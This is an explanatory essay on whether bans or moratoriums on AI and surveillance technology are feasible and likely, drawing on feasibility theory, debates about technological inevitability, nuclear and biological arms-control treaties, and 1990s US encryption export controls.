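# Banning AI and surveillance technology: what is possible and what is likely

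## What makes a ban possible, and what makes it probable

A ban is a legal prohibition on making, selling or using something. It can apply to only some of these activities, or only some buyers. A city can forbid its police to use face recognition while companies still make and sell it, and a government can forbid the sale of a chip to one country while its own firms buy it without limit. A ban that ends on a fixed date, or when a stated condition is met, is called a moratorium or pause. Governments have long imposed both kinds of ban on weapons, drugs and chemicals, and more recently on some software and computer hardware. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators now want bans or moratoriums on artificial intelligence (AI), above all on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most fields. Others want them on surveillance technology.

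A ban is possible, or feasible, if identifiable actors could bring it about and enforce it if they tried. Its probability depends on how likely those actors are to adopt, enforce and keep it. People who argue over proposed bans often discuss possibility when asked about probability, or the reverse.

### Relinquishment and its critics

Joy (2000), cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics posed a distinctive danger because their products might copy themselves. He concluded that defences against them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. That left what he called relinquishment, giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons.

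Joy thought that verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, got harder in proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Military and commercial nuclear technology were fairly easy to separate, and bomb tests gave off detectable radioactivity. The newer technologies had neither advantage. Companies were developing them for sale, so inspectors would have to look inside private firms and computer networks, and people would resist to protect their trade secrets and privacy. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt an oath like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice. He called the problem difficult but solvable, and complained that "we aren't trying yet".

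In the essay, Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost any product and perhaps copies of themselves, was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it has not happened. Inspectors hired in 2000 to stop it would have had nothing to find, and any early ban runs this risk. Joy would answer that waiting is also risky, because ideas need no mining or refining and nobody can recall them once they are out.

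*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that appeared on the website Extropy.org within weeks, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. "Unrealistic" can mean at least two things. In online arguments about AI risk, some people grant that a ban would work if governments passed and enforced it, but say it isn't politically possible. Others think a government might well pass a ban but achieve little, because a bomb programme needs large plants that a rival can find, whereas computers are everywhere and mathematics takes few resources. Both groups oppose a ban but disagree about nearly everything else. Advocates should work on public opinion if the obstacle is votes, but if it is detection they need better inspection, which public alarm won't provide.

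A ban can be feasible technically, legally or politically. It is technically feasible if someone can detect breaches and stop enough of them for the ban to achieve its purpose. It is legally feasible if some authority has the power to impose it and the courts would let it stand. An American state, for example, can restrict what its own police do but cannot run a foreign trade policy. A ban is politically feasible if advocates could get the people with the power to impose it to do so. Making a ban more feasible in one way can make it less feasible in another. A narrow rule usually wins more votes but is harder to enforce, because inspectors must distinguish permitted activity from forbidden activity. For this reason, some advocates of stopping AI altogether argue that a complete halt would be easier to enforce than a set of safety rules. They may be right, but a complete halt is also harder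 to get through a legislature.

### What philosophers mean by "feasible"

Political philosophers have worked on the meaning of "feasible" mostly because they accuse one another's theories of being infeasible. Their accounts differ on whether a ban is feasible when inspectors could find nearly every breach but nine in ten legislators would vote against it.

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposes two tests. The first has a yes-or-no answer. An agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if doing so violates no hard constraint, such as a law of logic, physics or biology. The second is a matter of degree and depends on soft constraints, which are economic, institutional or cultural and which people can change over time. One outcome is more feasible than another if the agent is more likely to bring it about given those constraints. An unpopular ban passes the first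 test because no law of nature stops a parliament from voting for it. It does badly on the second, but can become more feasible as opinion changes.

In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith argues that a yes-or-no test is close to useless in politics, where people need to rank options and seldom need to rule one out entirely. She also asks who would carry out the action. In her example, a vineyard's grapes will soon rot. A fruit-pickers' union can harvest them, one person cannot, and scattered people with no way of making joint decisions do not count as an agent at all. Joy wrote about what humanity might agree "as a species", but a species has no procedure for agreeing, unlike a parliament or a group of governments bound by a treaty. Lawford-Smith also counts abilities that an agent can acquire over time. Someone who speaks no Portuguese can enrol in a course today and speak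 it later, and by the same reasoning a government with no inspectors can train some.

The definition of "possible" given above comes closest to that of Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*. They define an action as feasible if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success on trying. They distinguish this from logical and physical possibility. Nothing in physics prevents a person with no medical training from performing successful brain surgery, but it isn't feasible because an attempt would have no reasonable chance of success. They also distinguish feasibility from likelihood, with the example of a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday instead of watching his daughter play hockey. His going is improbable but still feasible, because nothing prevents him and he would give up little by going.

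On this account, the hostile legislature is like the lazy father, and the unpopular ban is feasible because the legislature would pass it if it tried, which here means voting yes. A single senator who introduces the bill will fail however hard she tries. The ban is therefore feasible for the legislature but not for her, and an advocate who says "we could do this" needs to know which of them "we" refers to.

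Wiens objected in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that this kind of account assumes people try, and so overlooks whatever prevents them from trying. Suppose legislators never vote on a ban because industry money decides who sits on the relevant committee. Calling the ban feasible because a vote would settle the matter leaves out what an advocate most needs to know. The best remedy is probably to keep the conditional definition of "possible" and treat obstacles to trying as reasons a ban is less probable.

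In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) asks whether refusing to act can cancel a duty to act. He says that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up, so her unwillingness to do it does not show that she is unable to. For example, some men cannot stand to sit in a business meeting with a woman. The people who arrange meetings may have to plan around that, but it does not excuse the men. Similarly, if a ban is right and nine in ten legislators vote against it, they are at fault, and their opposition does not weaken the case for the ban.

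This gives advocates of a ban less support than it seems to, because Estlund is defending principles of justice, and a ban is an institutional proposal. He grants that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. He also discusses Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it if he accepts. Many people conclude that he ought not to accept. A government that would pass a ban and then underfund the inspectors is in the same position. Passing and enforcing the ban might be its best option, but passing it without enforcing it could be worse than doing nothing if careful laboratories stopped work and careless ones carried on.

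### Three probabilities

A ban that achieves its aim has to get through three stages, so its chance of success is a product:

P(the ban achieves its aim) = P(adopted) × P(enforced, if adopted) × P(lasts long enough, if enforced)

Each term after the first assumes that the previous stage has happened. To estimate the middle term, we assume that the law is already in force and that everyone is as free to cheat as they are now, apart from the penalties. Legislators' reluctance should not affect this estimate, because the first term already accounts for it.

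Two examples with invented numbers show how the terms interact. A ban that is hard to pass but easy to enforce might have a 5% chance of adoption, a 70% chance of enforcement once adopted, and a 50% chance of lasting long enough once enforced. Its chance of success is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0175, or 1.75%. A popular but nearly unenforceable ban might have a 60% chance of adoption, a 10% chance of enforcement once adopted, and the same 50% chance of lasting. Its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

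The popular ban is more likely to succeed. But if adoption counts as trying, the unpopular ban would succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, compared with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the popular one. The unpopular ban is therefore seven times as feasible in Brennan and Southwood's sense, but only a little over half as likely to succeed overall. Someone who reports only that a ban "could work", or only that it "has the votes", leaves out most of the calculation.

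The stages in the formula are linked. A frightening accident might raise all three terms at once, and the compromises that win votes may weaken inspection. The meaning of "long enough" depends on the aim, and a moratorium meant to delay a technology by five years can succeed where a permanent prohibition would fail. Enforcement is a matter of degree, so the formula needs a stated standard, such as a maximum number of violations a year. Finally, anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and ignoring that each success makes the next one likelier, though this error is easier to watch for with only three steps.

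### Is technology inevitable?

Some people think the product is close to zero for any important technology, however the law is written. Fisher and Severini (2025) found in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over the long-term future of AI stem much more from disagreements about the history of technological change than from disagreements about the systems themselves. If so, that history is worth examining.

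Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the boldest recent case that bans can only delay a technology. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they write for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and the piece ends by inviting readers to apply to work there. Their main evidence is that people working separately often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, each found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also develop similar things. When Cortés reached Mexico, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. As an example of a failed ban, they cite Britain's law against exporting industrial machinery,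 which did not stop smugglers from taking the designs abroad.

The pairs of inventors show that aluminium did not depend on Hall. They are weaker evidence about bans, because a ban aims to stop everyone in a jurisdiction at once, and a survey of inventions cannot include the ones that nobody made. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and several states built them. They accept human cloning as a counterexample so far, but add that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. This leaves them with the narrower thesis that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. They allow that it may be possible to delay even such a technology, which is all a moratorium is meant to do.

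In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas drew the opposite conclusion from the historical record. His examples include Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, which was never built, and the Tokugawa shoguns' ban on firearms in Japan, which he says lasted 250 years. The Soviet Union dropped an early version of the internet. Most of the thirty-odd states that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. Maas thinks such cases are forgotten because unbuilt technologies leave little trace, and because people assume that anything a state declined to build must have been no good. He has since gathered about 160 possible cases, though he says many need much more study. Some already look doubtful. For example, he attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to a feeling that petrol engines were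 more masculine, but weak batteries would explain much of it.

The research group AI Impacts keeps a more selective list. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has three cases that its researchers investigated, each with an estimate of what somebody gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
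| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements; accidents served as warnings |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards have lopsided incentives, which slow medical research |

Each range spans a factor of ten, and nobody has investigated a longer list of "plausible" cases, from airships to fracking. Still, the forgone sums are large enough to refute the claim that people always build what pays. They are weaker evidence against the narrower thesis, because much of the gain from a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, while a company that trains a better AI model can charge for it.

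Timing also affects how likely a ban is. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that regulation stops innovation far more easily than it stops proliferation, because invention needs money, skill and a settled legal order all at once, while copying needs much less. A reader replied that a firm can train and sell an AI system within a year and recover its costs a few years later. Nuclear power paid off far more slowly, so a government had less to lose by restricting it. Maas similarly concedes that past restraint came more easily where a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI does not fit that description. The historical record therefore supports a low probability for a ban on AI, but falls well short of proving that the probability is zero.

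### Forecasts that change the outcome

Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that although technology may not drive history, influential people believe it does, and that their belief "has real consequences". One consequence is that legislators give no time to a bill that everyone expects to fail, and agencies train no inspectors to enforce it. The bill's failure then seems to confirm the expectation.

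Between governments, the belief that a ban will never happen can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two rivals each value the outcomes like this: 4 if both refrain from building some system, 3 for building it alone, 2 if both build, and 0 for refraining while the other builds. If *p* is the chance that the other side refrains, then refraining is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Refraining is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that both believe a ban will never happen will therefore both build, though each would have preferred that neither did. If building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, building is better whatever the other side does, and the pessimists are right. Much of the disagreement over AI bans is about which of these two games governments are playing, though few people in the debate put it in those terms.

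A writer at the Cosmos Institute calls the belief that the future is fixed in advance "technocalvinism" and objects to it on moral grounds, because it implies that nobody is to blame for hastening that future.

Expectations can also work in favour of a ban, even one that the police could hardly enforce. Researchers generally want to publish, and most want to believe that their work is decent and that their neighbours think so too. Firms need lawyers, investors and insurers, all of whom dislike illegal projects. If a government outlawed research aimed at superintelligence, many people would leave the field long before anyone enforced the law. Maas gives an example in which a rumoured law was enough: inventors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This deterrence works best on scrupulous people and has little effect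 on a secret state programme. Whether it helps depends on how far the work can go without the people who leave.

### What a ban can act on

AI and surveillance systems are made of several things, and a government can aim at any of them.

| Target | What a government might forbid | What officials could check | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Certain research, or work for certain foreign firms | Employment records, publications | Knowledge travels with its owner |
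| Code | Publishing or exporting a program | Public websites, sales | Copies cost almost nothing |
| Data | Collecting or using it, such as images of faces | Company records | Origins are hard to trace |
| Chips | Selling them, or gathering many in one place | Factories, shipments, data centres | Smuggling, older stock |
| Finished models | Training, releasing or selling them | Servers, customer accounts | A leaked copy can run elsewhere |
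| Uses | Identifying people in a crowd, for example | Purchasing records, court evidence | The technology stays available |

Chips attract the most attention because officials can count them and because only a few firms can perform some of the steps in making them. Such a step is a chokepoint, since whoever controls those firms controls the rest of the supply chain. Chips also let regulators base a rule about models on a number. The computation used to train a model, or its compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a compute threshold is the amount above which a legal rule applies.

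Governments most readily restrict code, chips and finished models through export controls, which require a licence before an item, software or knowledge goes to certain countries, people or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses. An exporter looks the item up on a control list, then considers the destination, the buyer and the buyer's purpose. Depending on the combination, the exporter may be able to ship at once, rely on a standing exception or have to apply to BIS for a licence. BIS consults other departments, then approves the application, attaches conditions or refuses. It often announces its policy on applications beforehand, and where it presumes refusal, the licence requirement is in effect a ban on sale.

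The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that it usually refuses. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national is a "deemed export" even inside the United States, so an engineer in California may need a licence to explain a process to a colleague on a work visa. Export controls generally leave Americans free to make and use the technology at home. An administration can adopt a control quickly because it needs no new vote in Congress, and a later administration can withdraw it just as quickly.

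An arms-control treaty, a city's rule for its police and a licence for chips have little in common on paper. Five questions make them comparable:

1. What did the rule forbid, and to whom?
2. What could officials count or inspect?
3. How did people get round it?
4. How long did it last, and why?
5. What did it change?

The answers about inspection and evasion help estimate how likely a ban is to be enforced, and the answer about duration helps estimate how likely it is to last. The last question is included because a ban can last for a long time and still miss its aim, or collapse after achieving the delay its drafters wanted. A draft treaty or pending bill has no such history, so any claim about how it will be evaded or how long it will last is a forecast.

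## Nuclear material and biological research: one treaty with inspectors, one without

Two Cold War treaties restrict technologies that hospitals, universities and power companies also use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids every member to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Nearly every country belongs to both, and both have stayed in force for more than half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check on the NPT's members, but the BWC has no inspectors.

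The nuclear treaty is an unequal bargain. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while the other members gave up the bomb and kept the right to nuclear power (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*). These members may therefore run reactors and even enrich uranium, so inspectors have to check that none of the material goes into a weapon.

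### Why nuclear material is checkable

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, isotopes of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Plutonium for weapons normally comes from reprocessing, which separates it from uranium that has been in a reactor. Engineers developed reprocessing for the wartime American bomb and later found civilian uses for it.

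Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by separating isotopes that are almost identical chemically and physically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls it the main barrier to making uranium suitable for weapons, because it is difficult and expensive. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to between 3.5% and 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90% or more. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched and could in principle be used in a weapon.

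The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in production. It is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which would need further enrichment first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

Some critics think these figures are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to divide the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by about eight, to 1 kg and 3 kg. It also considers 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20%, which contains about 75 kg of uranium-235 and counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into nearly three, because almost all the uranium-235 would end up in the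 product. The critics may well be right, but inspectors could still measure material against a lower figure.

Nuclear material can be counted, which makes inspection easier. If inspectors can establish whether 8 kg of plutonium is missing, they don't have to work out what a government intends. Uranium doesn't multiply in storage, and engineers can use a reactor's fuel and power records to estimate how much plutonium it has made.

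### Safeguards, step by step

Safeguards begin with a declaration in which the government gives the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. The government then reports changes as they happen.

The next step is material accounting, which resembles checking a shop's stock against its receipts. The operator divides each plant into areas and calculates for each one:

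material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If the operator measures 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. A thief may have taken it, but scales are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes, so inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. In a big plant, the measurement error can be alarmingly large. A plant that reprocesses 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. More frequent stocktaking and better instruments reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it.

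Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. An inspector who has measured a container's contents closes the container with a numbered seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras record movements in storage halls and around reactors. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to repeat their measurements.

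During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count items, take readings with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. The sooner someone could use the material, the sooner inspectors aim to detect a loss. The target is about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA says the purpose is to alert the world early, and it has no power to seize the material.

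Inspections of declared nuclear material can work perfectly while a government builds a bomb with material it has not declared. Iraq was a member of the NPT and accepted such inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at a site that other inspectors had been visiting for years.

In 1997, the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that governments can choose to sign. Those that adopt it must report on uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. In about 2021, the IAEA counted 136 countries with a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. It also complained that funding had not kept pace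 with its work.

The inspection system is designed to stop new nuclear powers from emerging and does little to restrain existing ones, so inspectors have much less to do in countries that already have the bomb. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five recognised nuclear powers the IAEA drew conclusions only about material in selected facilities. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, it checked only particular items and sites. Britain's protocol (UK government, 2018) calls for information on uranium mines that produce for a country without nuclear weapons, and on the scale of operations linked to such a country's fuel supply.

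### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 a reporter asked John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty against nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He imagined a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons too. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). About 90% were American or Russian, so the arsenals remained enormous even though few countries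 had nuclear weapons.

Kennedy's remark, often cited as a failed prediction, included the condition "unless we are successful". American and Soviet negotiators were then arguing over whether to allow seven inspections or three. That August, they and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They avoided the argument about inspections by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. Kennedy's alarm may have helped to prevent what he forecast.

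Alliances are one of several other explanations for the low number, because a country under American protection had less reason to build its own bomb. In February 1963 the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Arms in Europe* reported that Kennedy had promised to keep American troops in Europe as long as the allies wanted them, and to give the allies a larger say in a shared nuclear force. Governments never created the shared force, but the troops stayed.

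Suppliers also made the necessary plants harder to buy. They advise against selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country outside the NPT or in breach of it, in guidelines reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012). A government that cannot buy a plant has to develop one, which costs a lot of money and makes inspectors or foreign spies more likely to notice.

Nobody can say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Scharre and Lamberth credit it with reversing or containing the ambitions of Libya, Syria, South Korea, Iran and South Africa, but they also say it succeeded because nuclear weapons are hard to build. Military force also helped restrain Syria and Iran. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Many other members of the treaty never wanted a bomb. The comparison between nine countries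 and 25 therefore overstates what inspections achieved, perhaps by a lot.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the treaty's worst failure, although the inspectors did their job. The country joined in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, so they asked to see two waste sites. The government refused and announced it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plutonium programme. When the deal broke down in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal. No other country has withdrawn from the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

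Other governments had therefore known for more than a decade that something was wrong. Verification had made enforcement possible, but they were unwilling to go to war and instead tried threats, fuel deliveries and negotiations. The NPT also lets a member leave on three months' notice, so a government can learn and buy what it needs as a member and then withdraw.

Iran has stayed in the treaty while enriching uranium close to weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that it held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. That contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported in May that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed. A count is of little use once inspectors can no longer check it, and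 the bombing gave Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep them out.

The conference that AP covered, at which the NPT's 191 parties review the treaty, ended without agreement after four weeks. It was the third such failure in a row, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) dates the last agreed document to 2010. Geo News reported that negotiators had already weakened the text by removing any mention of North Korea's programme and a call for talks to replace New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

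Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. The treaty does not depend on the conferences' final documents, and inspections continue in most of the world without them. The Iranian sites closed to inspectors are a more serious problem than the lack of a final document.

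### The biological convention

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vial of anthrax can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons laboratory. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends this definition because it will cover technologies not yet invented. But malicious intent is hard to prove, and NTI considers the resulting lack of verification the convention's critical weakness.

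Material accounting would not help much, because bacteria can multiply so quickly. Under good conditions, a common gut bacterium can double in about half an hour. With enough food and space, a microgram could grow roughly a billionfold in 15 hours, to a kilogram. A laboratory that had accounted for every gram could have a dangerous quantity two days later, and could destroy it all before an inspector arrived.

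A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. In 2022, Russia made the first such complaint, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme from the convention's other members. It signed the convention in 1972 and within two years set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and its institutes worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a separate military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and foreign governments suspected otherwise but had no proof. Western intelligence learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir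 Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

This history complicates Joy's case for relinquishment, which took the American decision to abandon biological weapons as its model. The United States did give them up, but the Soviet Union expanded its own program in the years that followed.

It is unclear whether inspectors would have caught Biopreparat. American and British experts who visited some of its sites in 1991 were convinced they had seen a weapons programme, despite their hosts' denials. But they had information from Pasechnik, and without it they might not have known where to look or what to ask.

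In the 1990s the convention's members tried to add a verification protocol. The draft would have required them to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, and a new organisation would have visited sites and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. The negotiations collapsed that year. The objection has some force, since a report that wrongly clears a laboratory could be worse than no report. It is weaker against investigations of specific incidents, such as the deaths in Sverdlovsk, where investigators can learn a good deal from blood and tissue samples.

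Dual-use industries can sometimes be inspected too. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 visit ordinary chemical plants. They haven't prevented every breach. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 comparison of treaty bodies, notes that Syria used chemical weapons, failed to comply with inspections and lost some of its rights as a member.

The BWC still has no inspectorate. In its compliance report of April 2025, the US government said Russia and North Korea had offensive biological programmes, but no international body can check the accusation. That September, President Trump told the UN that his administration would develop an AI system to verify the convention. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that such a system might look for signs of unusual genetic engineering. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute,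 considers using AI to monitor laboratory activity and analyse what governments report. Software might spot patterns that people miss, but it cannot examine a laboratory whose owner provides no data.

AI could also help people make biological weapons. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* argues that AI makes it easier to design sophisticated weapons but doesn't change the practical difficulties or the reasons not to use them. It says the leaders of China, Russia and the United States are unlikely for now to make a new commitment not to use AI in this way.

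### When arms control works

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) divides the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Governments are more likely to want arms control if a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, or if they fear that an enemy will reply in kind. The article cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

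Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether governments are able to obey it, whether they can check on each other and how many of them have to agree. In terms of the three probabilities, desirability mostly affects adoption, and feasibility mostly affects enforcement. Both affect how long a ban lasts. Applied to the two treaties, their conditions look like this:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
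|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very high | Low for most armies, since germs are slow and hard to aim |
| Horribleness | Very high | Very high, with an ancient taboo against poison |
| Fear of a reply in kind | Strong between nuclear powers | Weak where rivals have destroyed their stocks |
| Clarity | Clear about bombs, less so about enrichment | Clear about weapons, vague about research |
| Ability to comply | Good, because governments control the plants | Good for armies, harder across thousands of laboratories |
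| Verification | Strong for declared material, weaker for secret sites | Almost none |
| Countries that must cooperate | Mainly those that can enrich or reprocess | Any with a modern biology industry |

Scharre and Lamberth rate both the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as "generally successful, with some exceptions". The most likely reason the BWC has succeeded without inspectors is that most governments have little desire for biological weapons. They want, or might want, nuclear weapons, so the NPT needs its inspectors more.

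The biological convention's rating is less certain than the NPT's, though. The NPT's exceptions are fairly well known because inspectors look for them. The biggest breach of the biological convention stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, and a similar programme today might go undetected and make the convention look successful.

Lamberth and Scharre think that AI as a whole is a poor subject for a ban. The rule would lack the clarity of "no gas" because people could argue endlessly about what counts as AI. A government could also change its software as soon as the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre see more promise in controlling specialised chips, which inspectors could count in AI data centres.

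But a limit on computing power would have to keep falling, whereas the IAEA's 8 kg threshold has stayed the same. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, someone could match today's result in three years with a sixteenth of the computation. Running a trained model also takes far less computation than training it, and the model is a file that thieves can copy. Lamberth and Scharre therefore want export controls on certain trained models as well as on chips.

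## Encryption: the US attempt to control code in the 1990s

Anyone who wants to keep a trained AI model inside a country has to stop people from copying a file abroad. The United States tried to do the same with encryption software for much of the 1990s. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, called a key, can read it. Americans could write, buy and use any encryption at home, but until 1996 the State Department treated it as a munition, and exporting strong encryption required a licence that officials usually refused.

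For most of the twentieth century, strong encryption was used mainly by armies, spies and diplomats. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, gives one to anyone who wants to send them a message, and keeps the other to unscramble what arrives. This let strangers write to each other in secret without first meeting to agree on a key. The method alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) recount the dispute that followed. They firmly support encryption, and they wrote their history to warn the government against reviving the old restrictions.

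### From 40 bits to 56

The State Department limited encryption exports by key length. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys, and an eavesdropper with no better method has to try them one by one. Officials refused most applications to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, though they were more lenient about some uses, such as protecting financial data.

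A 56-bit key is only 16 bits longer, but each extra bit doubles the work:

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine it had built for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it could try every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. An exported product with a 40-bit key might keep out a curious colleague, but it offered no protection against a government.

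Key length, like uranium enrichment, is a number officials can check, but a programmer can often lengthen a key by changing a few lines of code.

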